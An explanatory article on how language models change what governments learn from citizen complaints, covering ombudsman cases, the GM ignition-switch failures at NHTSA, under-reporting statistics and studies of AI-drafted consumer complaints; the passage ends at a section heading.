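# How language models change what governments learn from citizen complaints

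## What a complaint tells a government

In public administration, a complaint is a statement from a member of the public to a public body that something has gone wrong. The term covers formal grievances about a school or hospital, requests to mend a broken streetlight, and tips about violations such as illegal dumping. Governments use complaints to put individual cases right and to find problems their own staff have missed. Clerks and caseworkers used to do nearly all the reading and sorting. Language models, which are AI systems trained on text that can write, classify and summarize it, now do part of that work, and citizens also use them to draft complaints. How much this matters depends partly on how well complaints informed governments before, which varied.

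### One complaint and its path

In May 2024 a mother in Buckinghamshire, England, complained to her council that her two sons were not receiving therapy. Each boy had an Education, Health and Care Plan, which legally requires the council to secure the support it lists. One boy's plan included nine hours a year of direct work with a speech and language therapist. By the time his mother complained, he had received four online sessions since September. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Buckinghamshire Council (24 012 399)* (2026), the published decision on the case, calls her Mrs E and the boys X and Y. The ombudsman investigates complaints about English councils, normally after the council's own complaints procedure has finished.

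The council answered twice. In July it acknowledged that X had received little therapy. It explained that its therapy service had stopped using a private subcontractor that spring and had since "struggled to provide for the large number of children" who came back to it. In September it admitted that contingency planning had been poor and offered Mrs E £150 for a "shortfall in communication". It did not arrange the missing therapy in either reply. The ombudsman found no evidence that the council had tried to work out how many other children were going without, although its own staff had written in July that the number was large.

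Mrs E turned to the ombudsman in October. The subcontractor turned out to have served just under 400 children. In February 2026, twenty-one months after the first complaint, the ombudsman found the council at fault for failing to protect X's provision and theirs. The council agreed to pay Mrs E £1,000 and to draw up a plan, with measurable targets, for every child whose therapy was falling short. The law also required the council's elected members to consider the report.

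A complaint like this one goes through drafting, intake, triage, routing, summary and counting before it reaches someone who can decide on a policy. To draft her complaint, Mrs E had to know the plans well enough to notice the missing hours and put them in writing. At intake, the council recorded what she wrote. Triage means deciding whether a complaint is relevant and how urgent it is. The ombudsman set aside events before September 2023 as outside the time limit and left a tribunal to decide how much therapy Y needed. Routing sends the complaint to the office that will handle it, which in Buckinghamshire is a senior officer in the service concerned for a first complaint and the central team for an unresolved one.

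Somebody then summarises the complaint. An analyst who saw only the words "shortfall in communication" would not learn that a child had gone without therapy. The summarised case is added to a count, which is also filtered. Local Government Lawyer's *Ombudsman calls devolution and reorganisation “once-in-a-generation” chance to fix public services* reports that in 2025-26 the ombudsman received 27,625 complaints, decided 22,006 and investigated 4,335. Councillors and ministers are last in the chain and often see only the totals and a few striking cases.

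Some contacts are never counted. Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, applied for a New York City identity card in September 2026 and rang 311, the city's line for non-emergency requests, to ask about it. In *AI to Amplify Civic Participation*, Tang (2026) reports that the operator was patient and quickly found a Mandarin interpreter, but that 311 had no request category for the card. Without a category, the operator could not open a case number and could only forward the question as feedback on the programme. A hundred similar calls, handled just as well, would have left no case either.

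### Redress and detection

Redress, meaning a remedy for the person who complained, requires an official to look closely at one case, while detection requires someone to compare many cases to find what they share. The two tasks also need different records. A caseworker settling a claim may not need the date on which a contractor withdrew, but that date may be the most valuable fact in the file for an analyst. In *Next Level Responsiveness*, Goldsmith and Swope (2026) make a similar distinction in city government. Patching a pothole after a 311 call closes a ticket, but a responsive city also uses residents' reports to plan and set priorities.

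Over many years, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions underpaid state pensions, mostly to women, because caseworkers neglected to set or act on manual reminders to review a pensioner's file, for instance when a spouse reached pension age. Computer Weekly's *Legacy, unautomated IT was root cause of human error in pensions underpayment* reports that up to 134,000 pensions were affected, and the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the underpayment of State Pension* (2021) put the arrears at £1,053 million. Professional Paraplanner reported that individual pensioners who complained were among the first to alert the department to the errors, along with a former pensions minister and a financial journalist who supplied examples.

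The National Audit Office found that the department could not review how many people were complaining about the same issue, so it could not judge whether an error had a systemic cause. An office in that position may correct the pension of everyone who writes in without learning anything about the people who don't. The department's quality checks helped little because they focused on changes to a claimant's details, such as a new address or a spouse's death.

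A complaint can also do more for detection than for redress. Mrs E's complaint eventually revealed the situation of nearly 400 children, but it led to little redress. So much time had passed that the ombudsman recommended no replacement therapy for either boy, and described the £1,000 as symbolic.

### Why governments rely on complaints

Political scientists usually discuss this reliance in terms that McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, coined for the US Congress and the agencies it oversees. In a "police patrol", legislators look for problems themselves by examining a sample of what an agency does. With a "fire alarm", they set up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups protest when an agency goes wrong, and they step in when someone does. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress prefers alarms with good reason, because patrols spend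 effort on agencies that are behaving properly and a sample can miss violations. Buckinghamshire had both. School inspectors had warned in 2022 that therapy capacity could not meet demand, and the council held meetings with its therapy service almost every month. These patrols revealed a general shortage, but it took an alarm to show that particular children were not getting what they were legally owed.

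Complaints inform a government only if people who see the problem make them, and the economist Albert Hirschman explained why those most likely to complain may have left. His *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) distinguished two responses to a declining service: people can leave it (exit) or complain about it (voice). Economists tended to see exit as a good way to discipline providers. Hirschman began to doubt this because the Nigerian railways performed badly even though trucks competed with them. The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* retells his explanation that the businesses with the most cargo to ship, and the most reason to complain, had moved to trucks, while the state-owned railway could tolerate the lost revenue. He thought public schools might suffer in the same way when the parents who care most about quality go private. A fall in complaints can therefore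 mean that a service has improved or that its best critics have left.

### Who complains and who stays silent

Many people neither leave nor complain. *A pain to complain* (2025), by the national patients' body Healthwatch England, reports that almost a quarter of people surveyed in late 2024 said they had received poor care from the National Health Service in the past year. Healthwatch Trafford's *NHS complaints system lets people down, warns patient champion* (2025) puts this group at 2,650 adults. Of these, 56% took no action and 9% made a formal complaint. Among people who did not complain, 34% believed that the health service would not use their complaint to improve anything. If that belief is common, a body that fails to learn from complaints will in time receive fewer of them.

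Complaints can show a government how common a problem is even when few people complain. If a random tenth of all people with bad experiences complained, an analyst could multiply the number of complaints by ten to estimate the total. The estimate becomes unreliable when some groups complain more readily than others. In *Set up to fail?*, a University of Manchester study (Thomas, 2026), an official in an English council attributed its low number of complaints to the ombudsman to its many disadvantaged families, who the official said were not "sharp-elbowed, upper middle class and educated". This is one official's impression, and it is difficult to test because nobody has a list of unreported problems. A district with few complaints about fallen trees may have few fallen trees, or it may have many and few residents who report them.

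Researchers call this the benchmark problem. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) gets around it for one large class of complaints. It uses 223,416 requests about street trees that the public made to New York's parks department, mainly through 311, between mid-2017 and mid-2020. When several residents report the same fallen branch, cities commonly record that the reports are duplicates. Once the first report has proved that the incident exists, every later one is evidence of how readily people in that place report such things.

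The method assumes that, while an incident lasts, reports about it arrive independently and at a steady average rate, λ (a Poisson process, in statistical language). Under that assumption the average wait before the first report, which nobody can observe, equals the average wait between later reports, which anybody can. So Liu and colleagues start the clock at the first report without counting it, and stop when the city inspects or works on the tree, or after a fixed period if that comes sooner. In the simplest version, the estimated rate is then

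λ = (all repeat reports) ÷ (all days on the clock),

and the expected delay between an incident and its first report is 1/λ.

Suppose two districts each have ten fallen branches on record, and each branch stays in place for ten days after the first report. Over those 100 branch-days, residents of the first district send 20 repeat reports. That is a rate of 0.2 per branch per day, which implies an expected delay of five days before a branch is first reported. Residents of the second district send five, a rate of 0.05, which implies a delay of twenty days. The official count is ten in both districts, but more branches in the second probably disappear before anyone reports them.

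With the real data, Liu and colleagues let the reporting rate vary with the type of incident, the inspectors' risk score, the condition of the tree and the location. The first report of a hazardous tree in poor condition took an estimated 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For root, sewer and sidewalk problems, which residents find harder to spot, the estimates were 111 and 221 days. Reporting rates differed between individual neighbourhoods by up to a factor of three. They were higher where incomes were higher and where more residents were white or had college degrees, and controlling for population density made little difference. Liu and colleagues do not treat any of these associations as causal. Some of the demographic patterns were different in Chicago, where they analysed over 900,000 reports.

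In the same study, neighbourhoods with more recorded incidents per tree tended to have slightly lower estimated reporting rates. A city that mapped incidents per tree to show where residents were most willing to report would therefore have picked out the wrong neighbourhoods. There are good grounds to trust the estimates over the counts. As one would expect, residents reported dangerous trees much faster than harmless ones, and the study also checked its method against storms whose dates were approximately known.

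Slow reporting was only part of the inequality. For the riskiest trees, the median time from occurrence to repair was at most two days in Manhattan and fourteen in Queens, and in the Bronx, residents reported quickly but the city was slow to act. The parks department has been considering several responses, including ranking jobs by when the damage probably occurred instead of when somebody reported it, and sending inspectors unprompted to areas where residents report little.

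The technique needs public incidents that strangers can see and report separately. It does not easily handle bed bugs in a flat, and it would not have helped with X's missing therapy, which only his family and school could have noticed. It also needs the duplicate reports. If a city's software merges these and discards the copies, it deletes the data the city could use to learn which residents it isn't hearing from.

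National totals are ambiguous in the same way. England's Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman received 27,625 complaints in 2025-26, a third more than the year before. In the office's *Devolution is a once-in-a-generation chance to fix broken public services*, the ombudsman, Amerdeep Clarke, called the rise a signal of a growing gap between what residents expect and what they get. She may well be right, but a total cannot show how much of an increase comes from worse services and how much from people becoming more willing or better able to complain.

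### Whether learning from complaints improves services

Complaints, biased or not, can reveal problems that affect far more people than those who complain. In 2023-24 the ombudsman received 54 complaints about Rochdale council, in the north of England, almost all about education plans like those Mrs E's sons had. While investigating one of them, the ombudsman found other families who had faced similar delays but never complained, and used a legal power to look beyond the original complainant. Thomas recounts that this uncovered a backlog of nearly 1,500 plans awaiting review.

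Whether services then improve is harder to establish. Thomas interviewed officials in 21 English councils about what they did with the ombudsman's recommendations, and examined 70 investigation reports. Senior officers said they had discovered gaps through the investigations. Several used a critical report to get money from their own councils, and one welcomed it as an "internal stick to beat the powers that be with". The clearest improvement was in a council that had neglected its annual reviews of children's plans. After the ombudsman's recommendations and its own internal findings, it appointed dedicated review officers, and delays fell.

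Other officials criticised recommendations to remind staff of a 20-week deadline that every member of staff already knew and could not meet because of the national shortage of educational psychologists. One said that complying would mean sending an email. A council can carry out a recommendation in full and change very little, which makes the ombudsman's headline figure, that councils act on 99.9% of formal recommendations, less impressive. Some findings also arrived a year or two after the fault, by which time the council had often dealt with it. Faster reading of complaints could help reduce that delay.

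The Manchester research's interviews with officials support the finding that complaints can uncover hidden failures and shift priorities inside a council, though how much families notice then depends on money and staff. Interviews with officials cannot establish the stronger conclusion that the ombudsman's annual review attributes to the research, that serious engagement with complaints "makes a measurable difference to residents' lives".

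### What a language model does with a complaint

A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word, and further training teaches it to follow instructions. To classify a complaint, an agency typically gives the model the text, a list of categories and an instruction to choose one. The model produces the label that best fits the patterns it has learned. If no category fits, the model faces the same problem as Tang's 311 operator, but it may pick the nearest category and leave no trace of the poor fit. An agency can partly avoid this by allowing the answer "none of these" and having someone read the complaints given that label.

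A language model summarizes a complaint by writing a new, shorter text, one piece at a time, based on the original and the instruction it was given. The result can look like a selection of the original's important sentences, but the procedure does not guarantee that every point survives. An instruction to state what the complainant wants would probably preserve Mrs E's request for therapy and might well drop the change of contractor, which was the clue to the other 400 children. A different instruction could do the reverse. However, a model can also read every letter an agency receives and group those that describe the same error, which the pensions department had no means of doing.

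Two measures describe how well a filter of this kind performs. Recall is the share of relevant cases that the filter keeps, and precision is the share of kept cases that are relevant. Suppose a council receives 1,000 complaints, 50 of them about missing therapy, and asks a model to pick those out. The model selects 60, of which 40 are about missing therapy. Its recall is 40 out of 50, or 80%, and its precision is 40 out of 60, or about 67%. Many systems give each complaint a score and keep those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold generally raises recall but gives staff more irrelevant cases to read.

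Staff notice poor precision within days because they receive the 20 irrelevant complaints. The ten relevant complaints that the model missed are among the 940 it set aside, and the council will not know they exist unless someone reads a sample of that pile. Each of those ten families loses its chance of redress. The effect on detecting the wider problem depends on which families were missed. If the model missed them more or less at random, the other 40 complaints still show the pattern, but if all ten wrote in halting English or came from one school, the council may miss a whole part of the problem.

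Recall covers only the complaints that people submit. If patients who received poor care complained formally at the 9% rate Healthwatch found, a filter with 80% recall would pass on the experiences of about seven in every hundred of those patients.

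## How complaint counts become a warning

A simple multiplication follows complaints from the incident to the analyst's desk. For a new fault, such as a contractor that stops visiting or a car part that fails,

complaints that reach the right analyst = incidents × share reported × share not deflected × share put in the right category.

Suppose a fault causes 1,000 incidents in a week and people report 10% of them. A fifth of those contacts are deflected, meaning they end, for example with a chatbot's answer, before anyone records them as complaints. Half of the recorded complaints go into the right category, so the analyst receives 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 complaints.

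These numbers are invented, but in any such calculation, halving one share halves the result. An agency that doubles the share of complaints it sorts correctly therefore gains as much as one that persuades twice as many people to complain. Sorting is also easier to check, because the agency still has the complaints it misfiled.

### Forty complaints against a background

Whether 40 complaints amount to a warning depends on how many others arrive in the same category. Suppose the category usually gets 100 complaints a week. If complaints arrive independently and at a steady average rate, as the New York tree study assumed about its reports, weekly counts follow a Poisson distribution. The standard deviation, which measures how far counts typically are from their average, is then the square root of that average. Here it is 10, and about seven weeks in ten will have between 90 and 110 complaints.

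An extra 40 complaints is therefore four times the ordinary variation. On a background of 10,000, where the standard deviation is 100, the same 40 would be invisible. The figure to watch is the ratio

new complaints ÷ √.

An agency might set its alarm to sound at 130 or more complaints a week, three standard deviations above the average of 100. Chance alone would then set it off about once in eight years. When the new fault adds 40 complaints, the average rises to 140 and the standard deviation to √140, or 11.8. Because counts are whole numbers, the calculation uses 129.5 as the threshold, which is (140 − 129.5) ÷ 11.8 = 0.89 standard deviations below the new average. The alarm therefore has an 81% chance of sounding in any one week.

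Only one thing changes at a time in the table, and the alarm threshold is always three standard deviations above the background, rounded up to a whole number.

| Situation | Background per week | Alarm at | New complaints | Ratio | Chance of an alarm that week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing lost | 100 | 130 | 40 | 4 | 81% |
| 30% of all complaints lost | 70 | 96 | 28 | 3.35 | 60% |
| 30% of background and 60% of new complaints lost | 70 | 96 | 16 | 1.9 | 15% |
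| New complaints split over four categories | 100 in each | 130 | 10 in each | 1 | 3% in each |
| Background quadrupled | 400 | 460 | 40 | 2 | 18% |

When complaints are lost evenly, the random variation shrinks along with the new complaints. This limits the harm, but only if the agency notices the lower background and resets the alarm. At the old setting of 130, the alarm would have about one chance in a thousand of sounding.

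Uneven loss lowers the chance of an alarm much more than even loss does. Because a new fault is unfamiliar, a chatbot or a clerk may mistake it for a known problem more often than usual. If the agency loses 60% of complaints about the new fault and 30% of the rest, the chance of an alarm drops to 15%. An agency that measured its losses before the fault appeared would have found 30% both in this case and in the milder one, where it loses 30% of all complaints, so it could not have told the two apart.

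More generally, a filter that keeps a share *r* of the background and a share *s* of the new complaints multiplies the ratio by *s*/√*r*. If it discards three quarters of the background, the ratio improves as long as it keeps more than half of the new complaints, and doubles from 4 to 8 if it keeps them all. This is the statistical case for triage, but it depends on *s*, the filter's recall, which agencies rarely know for a fault they haven't yet discovered.

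Misrouting weakens the warning in a different way, by spreading new complaints across categories. If the 40 new complaints are split evenly among four categories, each with its own background of 100, the chance that at least one of the four alarms sounds is only about 13%. An analyst who suspected the problem could combine the categories, but would then be looking for 40 complaints in a background of 400. The last row of the table has the same figures, although there every new complaint is routed correctly and the larger background comes from a rise in other complaints. With a background of 400, the fault would have to produce 80 complaints a week to bring the ratio back to 4.

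A fault that persists has a chance of setting off the alarm each week. If the weeks are independent, the average wait is one divided by the weekly chance, or about 1.2 weeks when nothing is lost and 6.5 weeks with uneven loss. At 1,000 incidents a week, the longer wait allows more than 5,000 further incidents. The agency could also add up several weeks of complaints before testing, which suits a slow fault better than a dangerous one. Over four weeks of uneven loss, there would be 64 new complaints on a background of 280, and the ratio would recover to 3.8.

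All these figures assume that the agency knows its true background, that the background stays steady, that the fault adds the same number of complaints on average every week, and that complaints arrive independently. The last assumption is the least realistic, because a single storm or television report can prompt hundreds of people to complain at once. Real counts therefore vary more than a Poisson distribution would. Drug regulators face the same problem when they count reports of suspected side effects. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) lists reasons why reports about a medicine may rise without any new danger, including seasonal use, publicity about an unfounded scare and duplicate reports.

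If such surges doubled the standard deviation of the background from 10 to 20, an alarm set at 130 would sound roughly four times a year when there was no new problem. Moving it to 160 would remove most of those false alarms but would reduce the chance of catching the 40 new complaints in a given week to about one in five. The percentages in the table are therefore optimistic for most real services.

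### The General Motors ignition switch

People can lose a warning in these ways even without software. In February 2014 General Motors began a recall that grew to 8.7 million vehicles in the United States. Their ignition switches could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which shut down the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and air bags. By June 2015 the company's compensation fund had approved 114 claims for deaths. *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts To Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns* (2015), a report by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, examined what the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had known before the recall.

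Drivers had been describing the fault to NHTSA since 2003. In September of that year, the driver of a Saturn Ion reported that the engine had shut off three times when a knee hit the keys, twice at 65 miles per hour. The database had a code for ignition switches, but the contractors who entered the complaint filed it under "Unknown or Other" and under headlight switches.

General Motors, which by law sends NHTSA regular reports of possible defects, was no more consistent. It classified one employee's account of a knee knocking the key as an engine cooling problem and another's as an electrical fault. It classified a service bulletin about keys that turned by accident as a steering problem. Consumers had to choose the affected part from 18 options that the website did not define. The person who first screened the complaints estimated that half to three quarters of them named the wrong part.

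That employee screened every complaint NHTSA received, about 330 a day by 2014, and spent about half his time on other duties. He decided within seconds whether each complaint might matter for safety. About 10% went on to eight advanced screeners, and the rest might never be looked at again. Between early 2013 and the recall, NHTSA received 926 complaints about the cars General Motors later recalled, and he forwarded 27, or 3%.

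By the formula above, a filter that keeps 10% of the background does no harm as long as it keeps at least 32% of the complaints about a new fault. The screener forwarded 3% of the 926 complaints about these cars, less than a third of his rate for complaints in general. The 3% doesn't measure recall, because many of the 926 must have concerned something else. He may have forwarded so few because he gave engine problems a lower priority, and drivers whose ignition switches itself off often report that the engine stalled.

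Of the 27 complaints he forwarded, 11 alleged that front air bags had failed to open. The advanced screeners closed them with notes such as "no actionable trend indicated". They were looking for a trend among the few complaints that had passed the first screening, and half of them told the auditors that they did not consistently search all the complaints for similar cases.

NHTSA also ran statistical tests on the quarterly totals that manufacturers submitted, but it had not consistently worked out what the results would look like if nothing were wrong. It was setting alarms without knowing the background level, which was 100 in the earlier example. Another of its tests could not process .docx files, the format General Motors began using in 2012 for most of its staff's reports. NHTSA noticed this only after the recall. The auditors found 13 such reports on the Chevrolet Cobalt that might have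 concerned the switch, and NHTSA's staff had reviewed one of them.

Better counting might not have been enough. In 2007 a screener proposed an investigation into air bag failures in the Cobalt and the Ion, citing four deaths and 29 crashes. A panel turned it down, partly because an investigator had found that comparable cars drew air bag complaints at a similar rate. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General attributed the decision to a flawed understanding of when air bags should open. The panel assigned one employee to keep watching the problem, but he left the agency in 2008 and nobody took over.

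NHTSA has since changed how it reads complaints. *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) explains that each complaint now goes to the division responsible for the vehicle's manufacturer, where staff read new complaints every day. In 2019 they judged that 32,482 of 75,267 complaints, or 43%, needed further review. Reading complaints more carefully moved part of the problem to a later step, ranking the possible defects. In a later audit, *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process for Safety* (2023), the Inspector General found that 74 of the 182 possible defects then under review lacked the score meant to rank them by priority. Some of the 74 involved fires and fuel leaks.

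### Comparing observed with expected reports

Drug regulators face a harder version of the background problem, because they seldom know exactly how many people took a medicine or what share of side effects people reported. They instead compare reports with other reports, using a method called disproportionality analysis. It divides the share of a medicine's reports that mention a particular event by the same share for all other medicines.

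Suppose a regulator has 500 reports about a new drug, and 20 of them (4%) mention liver injury. Of 100,000 reports about other drugs, 1,000 (1%) mention it. If the new drug had no connection with liver injury, we would expect about five of its 500 reports to mention it. The ratio of observed to expected reports is therefore 20 to 5, or 4.

Small numbers can produce a high ratio by chance, so regulators often test the lower end of the ratio's confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. In this example the lower end is about 2.6, well above 1. The European Medicines Agency warns that if regulators require the lower end to be much higher than 1, they could miss reactions that a medicine makes only moderately more common. Studies that compared several versions of the ratio found that they performed about equally well with suitable thresholds, and that the choice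 of threshold mattered more than the choice of version.

If 30% of reports are lost evenly across all categories, both shares and their ratio stay the same, although the estimate becomes less certain. Selective losses distort the ratio. If the regulator loses 12 of the 20 liver reports and nothing else, the ratio falls from 4 to about 1.6, and the lower end of the range drops below 1. The method also needs a comparison group that does not share the fault. A regulator that compares a drug only with others of the same class may miss a reaction that the whole class causes, and a council that compares its schools only with one another may miss a shortage that affects them all.

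Categories matter as much here as they did at NHTSA. In tests on drug reports, the second-finest level of the standard medical vocabulary has worked best. The European Medicines Agency lets analysts merge terms when someone reporting on a single patient could not reasonably be expected to choose between them. A complaints office could apply the same rule to its own categories, so that a driver whose car cuts out on the motorway would not have to know whether the engine or the ignition is to blame.

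*A Check Engine Light for the Automotive Industry*, by Jones, Kempegowda and colleagues, applied a related method retrospectively to NHTSA's own complaints. The method compared each vehicle model's rate of complaints about a component with a baseline for that component, and flagged differences that persisted over 180 days. It used only broad categories, because narrow ones split complaints about a single defect among them. It flagged 19 of the 24 models in the ignition switch recalls before the first recall, by more than seven years on average. It flagged the Ion in May 2004 and the Cobalt in June 2006.

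The result is encouraging, but it relied on hindsight. Jones and colleagues knew which cars to look at, and they found the relevant warnings by searching for "ignition" in summaries that a language model had written. Their electrical category also covers lights and sensors, so an early warning may have had another cause. Across all vehicles, the method produced 15,490 warnings from NHTSA complaints between 1996 and 2025, or about ten a week, and nobody has measured how many were false. In 2006, NHTSA would have had to pick out the Cobalt from the other warnings without knowing to search for "ignition".

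### When one report should be enough

Some problems never produce a rise in complaints. A fault that was already there when an agency began counting is part of its baseline, as Britain's pension errors would have been after a few years. Other problems are too rare to cause a noticeable rise. In 2011 NHTSA compared 22 vehicles with possible air bag problems. The Cobalt ranked fifteenth by consumer complaints, but fourth for deaths and second for injuries in the manufacturers' reports.

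Drug regulators deal with this by giving certain reports special attention whatever their observed-to-expected ratio. The European Medicines Agency's *Signal management* describes a list of conditions that get this attention, called "designated medical events", which are inherently serious and often caused by medicines. The second criterion matters because many patients who die while taking a medicine die of something else, and the agency cautions in its guideline that giving priority to every report of a death may produce many false signals.

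NHTSA instead requires fewer incidents when the danger is greater. Its generic risk matrix has five levels of frequency. A defect that could kill and that drivers would be unlikely to notice beforehand gets the top rating, red, at the second-lowest level, while a defect likely to cause only minor injuries never gets a red rating. A rating does not guarantee action. The Inspector General's 2023 audit followed up on ten of the possible defects with the highest priority scores. More than eight months later, five were still under review, and NHTSA had not opened an investigation into the three of those rated red.

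For a single report, the shares in the chain formula become probabilities. With the figures used earlier, a submitted report has a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% chance of getting past deflection and into the right category. If three people independently report the same event, the chance that at least one report gets through is 78%. An office that relies on single reports therefore needs a way for them to bypass the ordinary sorting and reach someone who knows what to look for.

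In the ignition switch case, one report might have been enough. A Wisconsin state trooper who investigated a fatal crash in a 2005 Cobalt found that the ignition had apparently been in the "accessory" position, which would have kept the air bags from opening. The trooper's report, dated February 2007, also cited five complaints on NHTSA's website about Cobalts whose ignition had turned off while someone was driving. Three of them mentioned a knee or leg touching the key. From one crash and these public complaints, the trooper had made the connection that NHTSA missed for seven more years.

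General Motors passed the report to NHTSA that June under a code meaning that none of the listed parts was involved. Two employees reviewed it, and neither noted the link to the switch. NHTSA's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) describes a channel that now lets police officers and other first responders report a death or injury directly if they suspect a defect, and attach photographs and documents. A report like the trooper's could now reach NHTSA without going through the manufacturer, but somebody there would still have to recognise what it meant.

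## Complaints drafted by language models

The Wisconsin trooper's report was valuable for its details, such as the position of an ignition switch and a knee that touched a key. When people ask a language model to write a complaint, they type in details like these, but the finished text may leave some out and add things they never mentioned. The model also makes complaining easier, so it affects who complains as well as what they write.

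### What changes in the text

Suppose Mrs E had told a chatbot how much speech therapy her son was due and how little he had received. A good draft of her complaint would include both figures and add the council's legal duty, which she might not have known about. A bad draft would refer to "a persistent failure to deliver appropriate provision" and cite three statutes, but leave out the figures. Both would sound competent, but an analyst could only use the first to compare her son's case with other children's.

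*Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints* (Harris, 2026) describes both benefits and problems of AI use in complaints to Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms. Harris, the service's chief operating officer, says that AI can help people organise their thoughts and overcome language barriers, and that clear, accurate submissions let his staff identify the central issue in a case sooner. He also reports submissions with fabricated laws, misquoted regulations and invented past decisions, which caseworkers have to check. In the most extreme cases, professional representatives answered a six-page provisional decision with more than 200 pages.

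Ireland's Office of the Ombudsman says in its *Policy on the Use of AI tools to prepare material for correspondence* that longer AI-assisted documents often lack the clear facts the office needs to assess a case. Ombudsman Western Australia's *AI in complaints* (2026) lists other signs of a machine-written complaint, including repeated phrases, references to laws with no clear connection to the problem, and unfilled placeholders.

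These accounts rest on staff experience, and staff are most likely to notice a model's work when it is bad, because a short, accurate complaint written with a model looks like any other.

The content of a drafted complaint depends heavily on the instruction the model receives. In *Utilising Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)*, Armstrong, Kulczynski and colleagues (2025) describe a complaint-writing tool for second-language speakers of English that they built and tested with the ombudsman of New South Wales, Australia. Their first prompt asked for clear, professional and concise text, and some of the results contained made-up details. The team studied the faulty outputs and rewrote the prompt several times. People who use a public chatbot have to spot made-up details themselves.

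### How many complaints models write

*The adoption and efficacy of large language models in US consumer financial complaints* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026) provides the largest count, covering 1,134,512 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau forwards complaints to the companies concerned and publishes the text if the consumer agrees. The researchers counted the complaints that a commercial detector rated at least 99% likely to be machine-written. Their share was close to zero until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and reached 9.8% by March 2024.

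An earlier draft, Shin, Kim and Shin's *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models* (2024), identifies the detector as Winston AI, which checks how predictable and repetitive a text is. To test it, the researchers had ChatGPT edit 100 complaints written before ChatGPT existed. The median score was 0.38% for the originals and 99.69% for the edited versions. But a quarter of the edited versions scored about 96% or less, so the 99% cut-off would have missed at least that many. The test was small and used only one company's model. The study also excluded short complaints, because the detector needs at least 500 characters.

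Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, estimated a higher share for the same bureau. They analysed 687,241 complaints with a method that estimates the share of a body of text that a model wrote or substantially changed, without judging individual complaints. The estimate was 1.5% before ChatGPT's release, when the true figure was presumably near zero, 15.3% in August 2023 and 17.7% a year later.

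The strict cut-off explains part of the difference. If it missed a quarter of machine-written complaints, correcting for that would raise the 9.8% to about 13%. The cut-off would probably miss light editing more often, which may account for some of the rest. Liang and colleagues suggest that growth may have been slow after August 2023 because most of the people inclined to use a model were already doing so, or because newer models had become harder to detect.

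Both counts end in 2024, so they are best treated as a baseline. In March 2026, Harris reported that up to a third of responses to the Financial Ombudsman Service's initial assessments, in a small sample of cases, appeared to be AI-generated or heavily AI-assisted. People who respond at that stage have already complained and are often contesting a finding, so the share among new complaints could be quite different. The NSW Ombudsman has also noticed more complaints that seem to be drafted by AI, but gives no figure.

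### Whether a model's help wins relief

Among complaints sent to the US bureau after ChatGPT's release, companies granted relief in 49.3% of those probably written by machine and 39.9% of those probably not. Relief means money or another remedy, such as a changed loan agreement, and the company itself records which kind it gave.

This gap could arise because people who use language models differ from people who don't. To separate this from the effect of using a model, Shin and colleagues used instrumental variables, which are characteristics that influence whether someone uses a model but have no other effect on the company's decision. They chose the share of households with internet access and the share of residents who speak a language other than English at home, both measured in the complainant's zip code before ChatGPT's release.

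The method first predicts how likely each complaint is to be machine-written, using these shares and controls such as local income and the type of complaint. It then estimates the effect on relief while accounting for the part of AI use that the first step did not predict, because hidden differences between users and non-users would show up there. The estimated effect was 6.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.9 to 8.9. Because of the hidden differences, users would have been less likely than non-users to get relief without a model, other things being equal.

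The estimate depends on the assumption that the two local characteristics affect relief only through AI use. To check this, the researchers examined 624,588 complaints from January 2017 to October 2022 and found that neither characteristic predicted relief. This is good evidence against a long-standing connection, but a new one unrelated to AI use could have appeared at about the same time as ChatGPT.

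In a further comparison, relief rose 5.7 points more in areas where people adopted language models than in areas where they did not. If models wrote a tenth of the complaints in an area and each gained 6.9 points, the area's average would rise by only 0.7 points. Even if models wrote 18% of the complaints, the share Liang and colleagues reported, the average would rise by only 1.2 points, so something else probably changed in those areas too.

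Copied templates could distort the result. *How Copy-Paste Credit Washers Wrecked The CFPB Database*, a blog post by the fraud commentator Frank on Fraud, reports that 204 templates account for about a quarter of all the complaint texts the bureau has published. Many aim to get entries deleted from credit records, one became popular through TikTok in 2023, and 45.8% of the templated complaints won non-monetary relief. If templates spread faster in some kinds of neighbourhood, and the detector mistook some of them for machine writing, the method would wrongly attribute the templates' success to language models. Shin and colleagues' controls for the subject and meaning of each complaint should reduce this problem.

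The language measure is also rough, because it counts fluent bilinguals along with people who struggle in English. The size of the effect depends heavily on the statistical model. For a complaint with a 40% chance of relief, the estimate in the 2024 draft implies a rise to about 71%. The published article added controls for meaning and treated the unpredicted part differently, and its main estimate implies a rise to about 48%.

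Three experiments with 1,010 participants give firmer support for the direction of the effect. Participants imagined handling complaints and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to offer compensation. ChatGPT had edited some of the complaints to improve their presentation without changing the facts. Editing raised the average rating by about 0.3 points in the first two experiments, the second of which used people who had worked in finance. In the third, where edited and original complaints were equally long, the gain was 0.17 points. Length may therefore have contributed to the earlier results, though the third experiment also used different complaints.

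Since the facts stayed the same, these gains came from presentation. This makes relief less useful for detection, because an analyst who treats a high rate of relief as a sign that a group of complaints is well founded will partly be measuring how well they were written.

### People who become easier to hear

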